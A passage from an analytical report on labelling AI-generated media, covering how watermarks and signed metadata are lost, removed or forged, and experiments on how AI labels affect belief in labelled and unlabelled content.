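The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act does not require this of platforms that merely host content. Lost marks mainly weaken the provenance-based standard, because information recorded when the content was made never reaches the audience. Some perception-based labels are lost too, because a label that a creator adds through a platform's own tool is part of that platform's interface and may not appear on a copy posted elsewhere. In the September test, only TikTok consistently wrote its own labels into downloaded files.

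Signed metadata can also stop passing checks as it ages. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State. Its credential passed a check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

### Marks that people remove or forge

The best evidence on deliberate attacks comes from laboratory tests. In the largest so far, *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tried 34 ways of damaging or removing a watermark on 32 image watermarks, and no watermark withstood them all. Many newer ones survived moderate compression, blurring and small crops. The strongest deliberate attacks defeated most watermarks added to a finished picture, but watermarks built in during generation held up considerably better.

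Gaussian Shading, one of the built-in designs that did best, did badly in another test. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports how four watermarks, including this one, held up against a removal attack that other researchers had published. It gives the probability that a detector scores a marked picture higher than an unmarked one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the attack, this probability was below 0.1 for all four watermarks, so the detectors usually scored the attacked pictures lower than pictures that had never been marked. A good result in one set of tests is therefore weak evidence that a watermark will survive other attacks.

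Newer designs withstand removal better. *SERUM* (2026), which presents a watermark for AI images, reports that its detector found more than 99% of marked pictures after several removal attacks, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures. The rate fell to about 90% under heavier attacks and to 58% under the harshest. These figures come from academic designs and do not show how well SynthID or other commercial watermarks would hold up. For text, even moderate rewording can be enough to evade detection, as the drop in OpenAI's detection rate to 17% shows.

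Forgery may do more harm than removal because it makes a true statement of origin look false. The forgery attack on the same four watermarks made detectors treat unmarked pictures as marked almost every time. Someone could use such an attack to put an AI company's mark on genuine footage, such as the security-camera recording from Gyirong, and a platform might then automatically label the footage as AI-generated. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call this a "reversal" attack, a term they also use for attempts to make synthetic content pass as real.

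Signed metadata can make a fake pass as real. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a researcher who got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image as though it were a photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking program still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. To protect users' privacy, C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that someone could replace a credential's time stamp without detection, which makes credentials less useful against recycled footage.

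Young and colleagues recommend durable credentials, which link a watermark to a signed record. They modelled 60 combinations of signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints under realistic attacks. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably yet*, only 20 gave what the researchers call high-confidence results. They want public checking tools to show only those results and leave weaker signals to forensic specialists.

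They also warn that a public detector can help attackers defeat a watermark unless the provider adds safeguards. But the EU and California require providers to make detection available to the public. Lawmakers have reason to accept some of that risk, because a mark can't protect people if nobody can check for it.

Removing or forging marks directly weakens the provenance-based standard. In the EU, it also weakens the perception-based standard, because an authority that finds no mark in a convincing fake has to prove by other means that AI was involved.

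### Getting around a test of appearance

A deployer can try to avoid a perception-based duty by disputing how people would see the content, without altering the file. For example, a website owner could publish a realistic AI video of a minister announcing a ban on petrol cars, then say it was satire when a regulator objects.

Claiming that the video is satire helps the owner little under EU law. Evidently satirical works still require disclosure, though in the same lighter form as fictional films. The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, looking at the work's style, where it appears and what the audience there expects. The ordinary duty applies if the nature of the work is unclear or if it informs as well as mocks. The owner would do better to argue that the video was too absurd for anyone to believe, because then it would not be a deep fake.

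Other deployers comply only nominally, with a notice that few people will see. The European Commission rejects information that people can easily miss, such as a statement hidden under layers of menus. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a visible AI notice inside 31 of the 141 posts that they classed as AI-generated or computer-rendered, and in 14 of those 31 it was only a small Gemini symbol in a corner. Only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were visible without opening the post's description, so a deployer who uses a platform's tool correctly could still fail to meet the legal duty.

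Who counts as the audience is also open to dispute. A company could show realistic invented footage to paying subscribers who know it is fiction, and a subscriber could then post it publicly for fun. The company would say it did not foresee this, the subscriber would be a private person, and the platform would only be hosting the clip. If an authority accepted the company's account, nobody would have to label the clip under the AI Act, however many people it fooled. The authority could answer that leaks of striking footage are foreseeable, but it would have to argue this case by case.

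Proving how viewers would react takes a lot of work. The three researchers who examined the 500 posts had long experience with AI content and revised their written instructions several times before they began, but their agreement on the main questions was only moderate to substantial (0.59 to 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They settled disagreements by discussion, sometimes after searching the internet or inspecting the account behind a post. They found the boundary especially subjective when a video mixed real and generated scenes. A regulator would have to do similar work for every contested post, then defend the result against the deployer's lawyers.

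The advantage of this standard is that others can apply it to the content without the maker's cooperation. The researchers found 29 unlabelled deep fakes without help from the people who posted them. The police in Meishan did not need a watermark to establish that the flood was false, because they could visit the park. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can act on such evidence without proving that AI was involved.

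When people judge content by how it appears, they are least likely to suspect the most convincing fakes. Marks can reveal fakes that experts miss. Five posts that the researchers had classed as unclear or showing no sign of manipulation turned out to have a platform's AI label.

### Are only honest makers marked?

The objection to compulsory marking is that it binds only people who have no wish to deceive. A fraudster can choose an open-weight model, use a provider that ignores the law, or remove the mark, while an illustrator's picture stays marked. The rule would burden harmless content and miss most of the content that led lawmakers to act. It might even help fraudsters if people take a missing mark as a sign that a picture is real. Indicator lists bad actors' use of tools that do not add marks among the problems that better platform labelling would not solve.

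The objection is right about determined deceivers, but many people who spread fakes use whatever popular tool is at hand and don't think about watermarks. The makers of the Nepal images and the Patriot Front clip used tools whose output carried SynthID. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) report in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* that a fake photograph of US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread widely in July 2026, and that detection tools identified it through an invisible watermark. Rules that require large providers to mark their output can expose such cases without anyone having to judge how the content looks.

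These examples show that some harmful content carries marks, but they cannot show what share of fakes would be detected that way. Fact-checkers can report a watermark only when they find one, so unmarked fakes never appear on such a list.

Critics of the mandates also doubt that the technology is ready. Golaszewski and colleagues warn that relying on C2PA too early could worsen misinformation, because people may trust false credentials and dismiss real content. They want independent security audits before lawmakers depend on the standard. Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, support wider use but want legal requirements to rise gradually as the methods improve. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, draws the opposite lesson from the poor audit results, telling Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

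Harris and the critics are partly discussing different failures. Harris has the better case on lost marks, because platforms could already read most of the signals they missed in September. But a legal duty to attach a mark doesn't make the mark harder to fake, so the critics are more convincing on forgery. Lawmakers could address both problems by requiring platforms to read existing marks now and requiring independent tests of how well each mark resists attack.

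Another reply to the objection is to help honest people prove that their recordings are real, rather than try to make dishonest people disclose fakes. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video appeared of an earlier encounter between Pretti and the Department of Homeland Security, and many commenters insisted that it was AI. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* uses the case to argue that camera makers, phone makers and platforms should preserve a chain of custody for recordings, like the one courts expect for physical evidence. Unlike a fraudster, who has every reason to remove a mark, the person who filmed the encounter would have wanted to keep such a record.

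Signing needs secure equipment, however. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results unless its maker protects the signing process inside the hardware. That process failed in the Nikon case. Most recordings will also lack signatures for years, including those made by witnesses with older phones. Young and colleagues want the industry to keep people from using a missing signature to discredit genuine footage.

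## What a label does to content that has none

People may doubt genuine footage because it has no signature, or believe a fake because it has no AI label. Someone who has just seen several pictures labelled "AI-generated" may assume that the next, unlabelled picture is a photograph. Shane and colleagues wondered whether AI labels would have such an "implied un-manipulated effect". They borrowed the idea from research on fact-checkers' warnings, where psychologists had already measured a similar effect.

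### Warnings on false headlines

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began labeling false news stories with the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked how such warnings affect false stories that fact-checkers never check.

Pennycook and colleagues began with a mathematical model of a sensible reader, who has some initial belief that a headline is true and a rough idea of how often fact-checkers examine headlines and how often they make mistakes. If a headline has no warning, fact-checkers may not have examined it, or they may have examined it and passed it. The reader in the model cannot tell which, but the second possibility leads them to trust the headline slightly more, whatever they initially believed. The researchers call this the *implied truth effect*.

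In the summer of 2017, researchers tested whether putting warnings on some headlines makes the others seem more accurate. They showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines each, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw Facebook's warning on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 0.032. Headlines without a warning gained 0.011 compared with the same headlines in the group that saw no warnings, and the false ones gained about as much as the true ones.

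Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the notice. For a second study in 2019, Pennycook and colleagues put a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture. They recruited 1,568 people who said they would share political content on social media, showed each of them 16 true and 16 false headlines, and asked which ones they would consider sharing. One group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and another also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones.

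| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

Stamping some headlines "FALSE" nearly halved people's willingness to share them, but it made people more willing to share unstamped false headlines than they would have been without any stamps. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this increase. Participants' own explanations fit the model. When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3% believed that fact-checkers had examined and approved the rest, compared with 16.0% when both stamps were used.

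The remedy had the drawback of making people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp. The participants were paid online workers making hypothetical sharing decisions, so the percentages are a poor guide to behaviour on Facebook. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy, since it matched the model's predictions in both studies.

Pennycook and colleagues also worry about delays in labeling. Facebook took more than three days to attach its notice after fact-checkers disputed a story, according to a company email leaked in 2017. During those days the story circulated without a warning, next to others that had one. Platforms can avoid this delay with AI labels if they read a mark in the file at upload, but not if they have to wait for a fact-checker.

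### What AI labels do to the images that carry them

Unlike a fact-check, an AI label need not address whether content is true. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish a *process label*, which describes how content was made, from a *harm label*, which warns that it may mislead. In two experiments in late 2023, they showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, with a label for some participants. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading.

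Every label lowered belief in the post's claim. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the process label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how far people's answers typically fall from the average), "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" was small enough to be due to chance.

The second experiment used labels built from separate statements. Mentioning that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.18 on average, and mentioning that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.14. A label with both statements had the largest effect, 0.34, although neither statement increased the effect of the other.

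"AI-Generated" on its own had no measurable effect on people's stated willingness to share a post in either experiment (estimates of −0.04 and −0.07). In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced willingness to share. Regulators therefore have less reason to rely on a process label to slow the spread of fakes than to make people doubt them.

Participants also reported that the process label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, though it described only how the picture was made. If people take "AI-generated" to mean "probably false", they may also assume that unlabeled content is probably true.

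Wittenberg and colleagues raised that possibility but could not test it, because each person saw only one post. All the images were also AI-made and misleading, so disbelieving them was always correct. Some participants said they had not noticed the label at first, and more people would presumably miss it in a busy feed.

### What AI labels do to the images around them

Testing for spillover requires a feed in which some images have labels and others do not. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, built one for 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six showed real news photographs and six showed images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three of the six AI images were labeled "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated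 whether the event shown in each post had taken place.

The process label lowered that rating by 0.27 standard deviations and the harm label by 0.28. This similarity is weak evidence that the wording hardly matters, because smaller text under "Misleading" also told participants that AI had generated the media. Pawelczyk and colleagues were therefore comparing a process label with a mixture of the two kinds. The American results, which favoured "Manipulated" over "AI-Generated", are better evidence on whether wording matters.

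Posts without labels became slightly more believable, with ratings rising by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.057 standard deviations. This was about one-fifth of the direct effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this an *implied authenticity effect*, meaning that AI labels on some items make unlabelled items seem more likely to be real. They combined the two label groups for this estimate, so it does not show whether one wording affects unlabelled posts more than the other.

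Whether this is a concern depends on which unlabelled images gained. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for AI images without labels, and the smaller rise could easily be chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to establish the difference. If it is real, much of the spillover is welcome, because people may trust real photographs too little. In the British newsletter experiment, people suspected a genuine protest photograph of being synthetic almost half the time.

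Other evidence on unlabelled AI images is mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger experiments, in which 11,044 respondents evaluated political news posts. Exposure to partial labelling also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled content in these experiments. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on whether people thought a human had made an unlabelled AI image. They explain that seeing labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical of images in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

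The scepticism might not last, and short experiments cannot show whether it will. People who see labels every day may stop being reminded of AI by them but still find a missing label reassuring, which would make them more likely to believe unlabelled content. They could equally become more sceptical if they come across many obvious AI images that have no label.

AI labels also benefit another group of images, for a worse reason. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the US and EU 24 posts each. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and in each half, true and false claims were equally common. One false claim, paired with a human-made image, was about an unknown species seen in Chernobyl.

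Participants who saw labels rejected 84.9% of the false claims that came with AI images, compared with 82.1% in the group without labels. But labels also made participants worse at rejecting false claims that came with human-made images. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, partly because they also doubted true claims illustrated with AI images.

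The staged video of drowned women is human-made and makes a false claim, so it would properly have no AI label. The experiment suggests that some viewers would have found it easier to believe if they had just seen AI labels on other flood videos. AI labels can therefore make people more vulnerable to a kind of deception that neither disclosure standard covers.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also tested a feed with errors, in which a third of the AI images lacked a label and a third of the human-made images had one by mistake. Participants who saw this feed believed more of the false claims with AI images than those who saw correct labels. Fewer of those images had a warning, so belief would have been higher even if nobody had inferred anything from a missing label. The result therefore doesn't prove that the missing labels reassured participants.

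### How many AI images need a label

The German results allow a rough estimate of how much labelling is enough to lower belief in AI images overall. Suppose a platform labels a share *c* of the AI images in its feed. Belief in each labelled image falls by 0.27 standard deviations, and belief in each unlabelled one rises by 0.057. The average change is then

−0.27*c* + 0.057(1 − *c*)

This equals zero when *c* is 0.057 / 0.327, or about 17%. Belief in AI images falls on average if the platform labels more than that share of them, and rises if it labels less. Belief would rise by 0.024 at 10% coverage and fall by 0.051 at 33%, the share of deep fakes with a platform label that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in August 2026.

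The threshold is uncertain even if the method is right. Pawelczyk and colleagues' margin of error for the spillover runs from 0.014 to 0.100, which puts the threshold anywhere between about 5% and 27%. Their estimate for unlabelled AI images alone would put it at about 11%. Pennycook and colleagues calculated that fact-checkers' warnings would do more harm than good if they reached fewer than a third of false headlines. Their sharing results give a similar figure, because sharing fell by 13.7 percentage points for false headlines with a stamp and rose by 6.4 points for false headlines without one.

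The calculation also rests on several assumptions that may fail on a real platform:

- *The spillover stays the same at every level of coverage.* Pawelczyk and colleagues measured it when half the AI images had labels. Pennycook and colleagues expect a smaller effect if people believe that most items go unchecked, so a platform with very few labels may do less harm than the formula predicts.
- *People notice the labels.* If a platform hides them in the description, the relevant figure is the share of AI images with a label that people actually see.
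- *Labelled and unlabelled images are equally dangerous.* This is the least plausible of the three, because people who want to deceive have the most reason to remove a mark or avoid declaring AI use.

Suppose a platform labels 60% of all its AI images but only 15% of those made to deceive. Belief in AI images overall would fall by 0.14 standard deviations, but belief in the deceptive ones would rise slightly, by 0.008. A platform that reported only its overall coverage would conceal this difference.

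The formula leaves out every image that AI did not make. A full account would count added trust in real photographs as a benefit and added trust in staged and recycled ones as a harm. Nobody has measured how common each kind is in people's feeds, so the total could be positive or negative. It would also have to include how much less people believe true posts that carry an AI label.

### When a missing label is good evidence

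Trusting an unlabelled image more than a labelled one can be reasonable. Suppose a feed has 1,000 realistic images, half of them AI-made, and the platform labels 60% of the AI images and none of the real ones. That leaves 700 unlabelled images, of which 200 are AI-made and 500 are real. An unlabelled image therefore has a 29% chance of being AI-made, compared with 50% for an image the viewer hasn't yet checked for a label.

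If the platform labels only 10% of the AI images, 450 of the remaining 950 (47%) are AI-made, so a missing label is very weak evidence that an image wasn't made with AI.

| Share of AI images with a label | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made, if half of all images are | The same, if one image in ten is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 33% | 40% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |

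The harm comes from reading more into a missing label than the platform's coverage justifies. If a platform labels 10% of AI images but someone believes it labels 60%, they will put the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated at 29% instead of 47%. This mistake is easy to make because coverage varies between platforms. In the September 2026 audit, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X labelled from 41% to 82% of test uploads, and a person who uses several of them is unlikely to know each one's rate.

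The experiments give little sign that people overreact to a missing label on average. In Pennycook and colleagues' second study, 16 of the 20 headlines without a stamp were true, so participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps had good reason to prefer the unstamped ones. In the German feed, three of the nine unlabelled images were AI-made. A viewer who knew this and had no other clue would have raised the chance that an unlabelled image was real from 50% to 67%, yet ratings rose by only about two points on a hundred-point scale. Participants were far from treating a missing label as proof, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Participants rated whether an event had happened, could look for clues in the pictures, and did not know how many images were AI-made.

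An average can hide large errors by some people. The 38% of participants who thought that fact-checkers had approved every unstamped headline were wrong about some of those headlines, while others may have ignored the stamps. Even a reader who draws the right conclusion from a missing label will be wrong about the fakes that were not labeled.

The inference is weakest when people judge whether a claim is true by how its image was made. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, human-made images accompanied false claims exactly as often as AI images did, so a missing AI label was no evidence about the claim, but participants still used it as evidence. In real feeds, AI images may accompany false claims more often than photographs do. That would partly justify the habit, but the habit would still fail for the staged drownings.

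These sums also assume that viewers learn nothing from the picture itself. That is fair for images like the protest photograph, but less so for a clip in which a man splits in two. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces, some with a correct or incorrect label, to compare reactions to the label with reactions to the picture. None of the three brain responses measured differed between real and AI faces. Two of them changed with the label, and a wrong label prompted a stronger sign of re-evaluation than no label. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen AI faces that people in an earlier test reliably recognised as artificial, so the study doesn't establish that viewers couldn't tell the faces apart. It does suggest that a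 label can affect how people look at a face as well as what they later report about it.

### Labelling real images as well

Pennycook and colleagues' "TRUE" stamps suggest a remedy, labelling real pictures too. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing labels such as "Human-made" or "Verified", and Mitrevska and colleagues also see a case for labelling human-made content. Platforms could base such labels on Content Credentials once enough cameras and phones supply them.

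The remedy works less well for AI than for fact-checking. A "TRUE" stamp means that someone has checked the claim, whereas a "Human-made" label shows only where the picture came from. The video of the drowned women would have qualified for a "Human-made" label, which would probably have made the words "Pray for Nepal" above it more convincing. A label with the recording date would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the video was older than the flood.

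Labeling real pictures would also make people more suspicious of real pictures without labels. In the second headline study, willingness to share unstamped true headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2% when other headlines were stamped "TRUE". People would be similarly suspicious of a witness's video of an arrest if it was filmed on an old phone that couldn't add a label, and the consequences could be more serious than fewer shares.

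Explaining the policy to users is easier, but the same study suggests it may not help much. Pennycook and colleagues told participants in advance that the unstamped headlines would include unchecked ones, and the implied truth effect still appeared. Information on each post might do better than a general notice. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a prototype that shows what a creator has declared about a post alongside the result of an automatic AI detector, so that viewers can see whether anything beyond the creator's word supports the disclosure. The 15 viewers who tried it used both kinds of information but questioned the detector's reliability. They did not always trust what an image showed, even when they approved of the creator's disclosure. The sample is too small to show whether the design would reduce implied authenticity among ordinary users.

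### What a missing label means under each standard

If everyone obeyed a provenance-based standard that required visible labels, viewers could conclude that AI had not made an unlabelled image, whatever it showed. If everyone obeyed a perception-based standard, the conclusion would depend on the picture. An unlabelled image of a flood that looked like a photograph would not be an AI fake, but an unlabelled image of a dragon could have been made by a person or by AI. For images that can deceive people, a missing label would mean the same thing under both standards, provided that their coverage was equal.

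The share of AI content that gets labelled depends on who has to disclose as well as on who complies. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 realistic images of real-looking events, half are AI-made, of which companies and other professionals posted 200 and private individuals posted 300. If every professional complied with the EU's labelling duty and no private user added a label, 300 of the 800 unlabelled images (37.5%) would be AI-made, even though nobody had broken the law. China's measures, which also bind private users, would make a missing label far more informative if people complied with them equally well.

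Viewers' expectations also matter, and they do not match the EU's rule. Before their experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held discussions with 18 people from the US and EU. Most concluded that platforms should label all AI images, and expected problems if only some were labelled. A few said they would lose confidence in the system faster if an *obviously* AI-made image had no label. The EU's perception-based duty deliberately leaves such images unlabelled, so these people would mistake the rule's intended result for a failure.

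Their disappointment could make them less likely to be falsely reassured by a missing label. Someone who regularly sees AI-generated dragons and talking mice without labels learns that AI content can go unlabeled. The same person may also stop paying attention to labels where they do appear.

A provenance-based rule with visible labels carries the opposite risk. If every dragon has a label, viewers may conclude that the platform catches nearly everything. In Pennycook and colleagues' model, a reader who expects more checking has more reason to trust unlabeled content. But the labels would be most complete for harmless pictures whose makers have nothing to hide. Because illustrators label their work reliably, viewers would be more inclined to trust a deceptive picture without a label. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not vary the number of labels in their feed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

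The wording adds a complication in the EU, where the way content appears triggers the deep fake label but the label's words describe how the content was made. Strictly, a missing label means that AI did not make the image or that the image would not deceive anyone. Few viewers will work that out. A label reading "Misleading" would be easier to understand, but its absence would seem to mean that staged and recycled footage was truthful, which no AI rule checks. A literal-minded reader can take less reassurance from the absence of an "AI-generated" label.

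Invisible marks produce the same problem for people who use detection tools. Suppose that half the images a fact-checker receives are AI-made and that one company's generator produced a fifth of those. If the company's tool never misses its own output and finds no mark in a picture, the chance that AI made the picture falls only from 50% to 44%. The message "no AI detected" would suggest a much larger drop, so "no mark from this company found" is more accurate, though clumsier.

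## Labels on too much: true content, minor edits and fatigue

If nearly every AI image carries a label, people have good reason to trust images without one, but labelling this broadly also has drawbacks. A platform may put an AI label on a real photograph that was only slightly edited with AI. Readers may believe a true item less because it has a label. People who see labels everywhere may stop noticing them.

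These problems have separate causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. A threshold for editing would keep labels off retouched photographs, but an accurate article written by AI would still be labelled. Even if a platform labelled AI content without mistakes, its users could tire of the labels.

### "Made with AI" on real photographs

A video posted by a Facebook user in May 2023 led Meta to expand its AI labels. It looped footage of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter in a way that suggested inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the video did not break the company's rule on manipulated media, because nobody had used AI to alter it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Board also recommended that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead people, rather than remove it.

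The recommendation depended on whether media could mislead. The labels Meta introduced in May 2024 instead depended on whether a file carried industry-standard signals of AI use or the person posting it declared AI use. That was easier to check, because software can read a metadata field instantly but can't easily judge whether a picture will mislead people.

The metadata showed that an editing program had used AI, but Meta's label did not distinguish trivial uses from major ones. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests in which changing a "tiny speck" of a photograph with Photoshop's generative fill triggered the "Made with AI" label. Painting over the same speck by hand would have left no such signal, even if the two pictures looked identical.

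The wording made this worse, because "Made with AI" under a wedding photograph suggests that the wedding never happened. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* summarises Meta's reasons for changing the label to "AI info", which was meant to cover content that people had either made or edited with AI. But PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) points out that the new wording did not change which pictures received the label. Retouched photographs still carried the same label as generated images. The new wording was less misleading about retouched photographs, but it told viewers less about generated images.

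Meta has since separated the two cases. According to a 2026 help page, the "AI info" label appears on the post itself when signals show that AI created the content. When the signals show only that AI modified it, users have to open a menu to find out. A photographer who used AI to remove a speck therefore avoids a label on the post, but so could someone who used it to swap a face.

On 2 December 2026 Meta extended its appearance-based labelling rule, which already covered realistic AI video and audio, to photorealistic AI images. According to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026), creators must label an image if someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo". Cartoons and other clearly stylised work are exempt, as are minor edits such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction. If Meta detects an unlabelled post that needed a label, it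 stops recommending the post, though the creator's followers can still see it. Accounts that do this repeatedly can lose recommendations altogether, as Sunnetci's *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (2026) also reports.

The duty to disclose now depends on how a picture looks, but Meta still relies largely on metadata to find pictures that creators have not declared. Meta acknowledges that it cannot label every AI item. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) doubts that enforcement will be effective, given how many AI-generated veterans and faith healers are already on the company's platforms.

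The penalty can also lead to AI labels on real pictures. If Meta wrongly flags a press photographer's genuine picture of the footbridge opening, the photographer can either request a review, which may take a few days, or restore recommendations by adding an AI label. Instagram promises that a label by itself will not reduce a post's reach, so a photographer with a timely picture has a reason to accept a false label. Instagram has introduced a "camera capture" label that could reduce such mistakes, but it covers only pictures taken with Instagram's own camera.

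### Why readers doubt true headlines

Instagram's promise covers only its recommendations, and people may still react to the labels they see. Altay and Gilardi (2024) measured that reaction in two online experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*.

In the first experiment, just under 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Half were for true stories from mainstream news outlets and half were for false ones from fact-checking websites. Each story had a human-written headline and one that ChatGPT had written from the full article, and each participant saw one of the two. One group saw no labels. Other groups saw AI labels on all the AI headlines, on half of them, or on half of the AI headlines and half of the human ones. A further group saw the label "False" on the false headlines. Participants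 rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it, from 1 to 6.

| Label | Headlines that carried it | Change in rating, compared with no labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | Written by ChatGPT | −0.17 |
| AI-generated, by mistake | Written by people | −0.18 |
| False | False headlines | −0.56 |

The label caused these drops, not the writing. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions slightly more accurate than the human ones, by 0.23 points. Labels lowered the accuracy ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount, so they did not help people tell the two apart. The loss was small next to the 1.32-point gap between true and false headlines in the group without labels, so a true headline with an AI label would still have seemed far more accurate than a false one without it.

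The second experiment, with 3,001 people in the US and UK, tested why the label had this effect. Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated" before showing them ten headlines, and let the others interpret the term for themselves.

| What participants read about the label | Change in rating, compared with no labels |
|---|---|
| No definition | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
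| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No clear change |
| AI improved the clarity and style of a journalist's text | No clear change |

People given no definition of the label reacted much like those who had read that AI did everything. When asked what the label meant, they agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article. ChatGPT had only written a headline and an opening sentence from an existing article, so participants doubted these stories partly because of a false assumption.

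This connects the loss of belief with Meta's trouble over retouching. If people take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything, the label will be most misleading on work that AI only slightly edited. Altay and Gilardi tested headlines, so applying their result to photographs is an inference, but the photographers' complaints suggest they feared that people would read the label this way.

Explaining the label worked in the experiment, but participants had to answer a question about the definition and then read it again before they saw any headlines. People usually give labels in a feed far less attention. A platform would have to fit the explanation into the label, with wording such as "AI polished this text", and would need reliable information about what the AI had done.

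### How far the loss of belief goes

Most participants in these experiments had signed up for paid online studies, and such volunteers can differ from the wider public. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) used a panel recruited from randomly chosen British addresses, so their estimates are a better guide to the whole population. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

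The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the drop was similar, at 4.2% of the range, although the two studies used different samples, texts and labels. The drop in their second experiment was smaller, at 2.4%.

Wang and colleagues also found that interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy and concern about misinformation in online news did not change measurably. They suggest that people's support for a policy reflects settled political views, which a notice under one article is unlikely to change.

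Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, reached a similar result with 1,601 Americans. Participants read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, with labels that attributed them to either AI or a human expert. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. The labels did not change that shift, although most participants believed them.

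A council that labels an accurate, AI-written notice about its swimming pool may therefore lose a little credibility without the notice becoming less persuasive. The same result suggests that labels may not protect people from AI propaganda, because a manipulative message would stay persuasive too.

### An experiment in which false posts gained

In these experiments, labels either lowered belief or left opinions unchanged. But in a 2026 experiment by Lin and Zhang, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, labels made correct posts seem less credible and false ones seem more credible, which the researchers call a "truth-falsity crossover effect". The experiment had 433 participants and used science posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo.

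The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* reports on a study in which researchers used GPT-4 to generate posts on subjects such as food safety and heart health, modelling the false ones on common online rumours. Some posts appeared under the notice "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Each participant rated eight posts from 1 to 5. Participants who disliked AI distrusted the labelled posts more, but even for them the label made false posts seem somewhat more credible.

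Lin and Zhang attribute this to people thinking of computers as objective. A rumour that sounds like plain fact might seem more authoritative coming from a machine, but a correct explanation needs context and judgement, so it might seem weaker without a human expert behind it.

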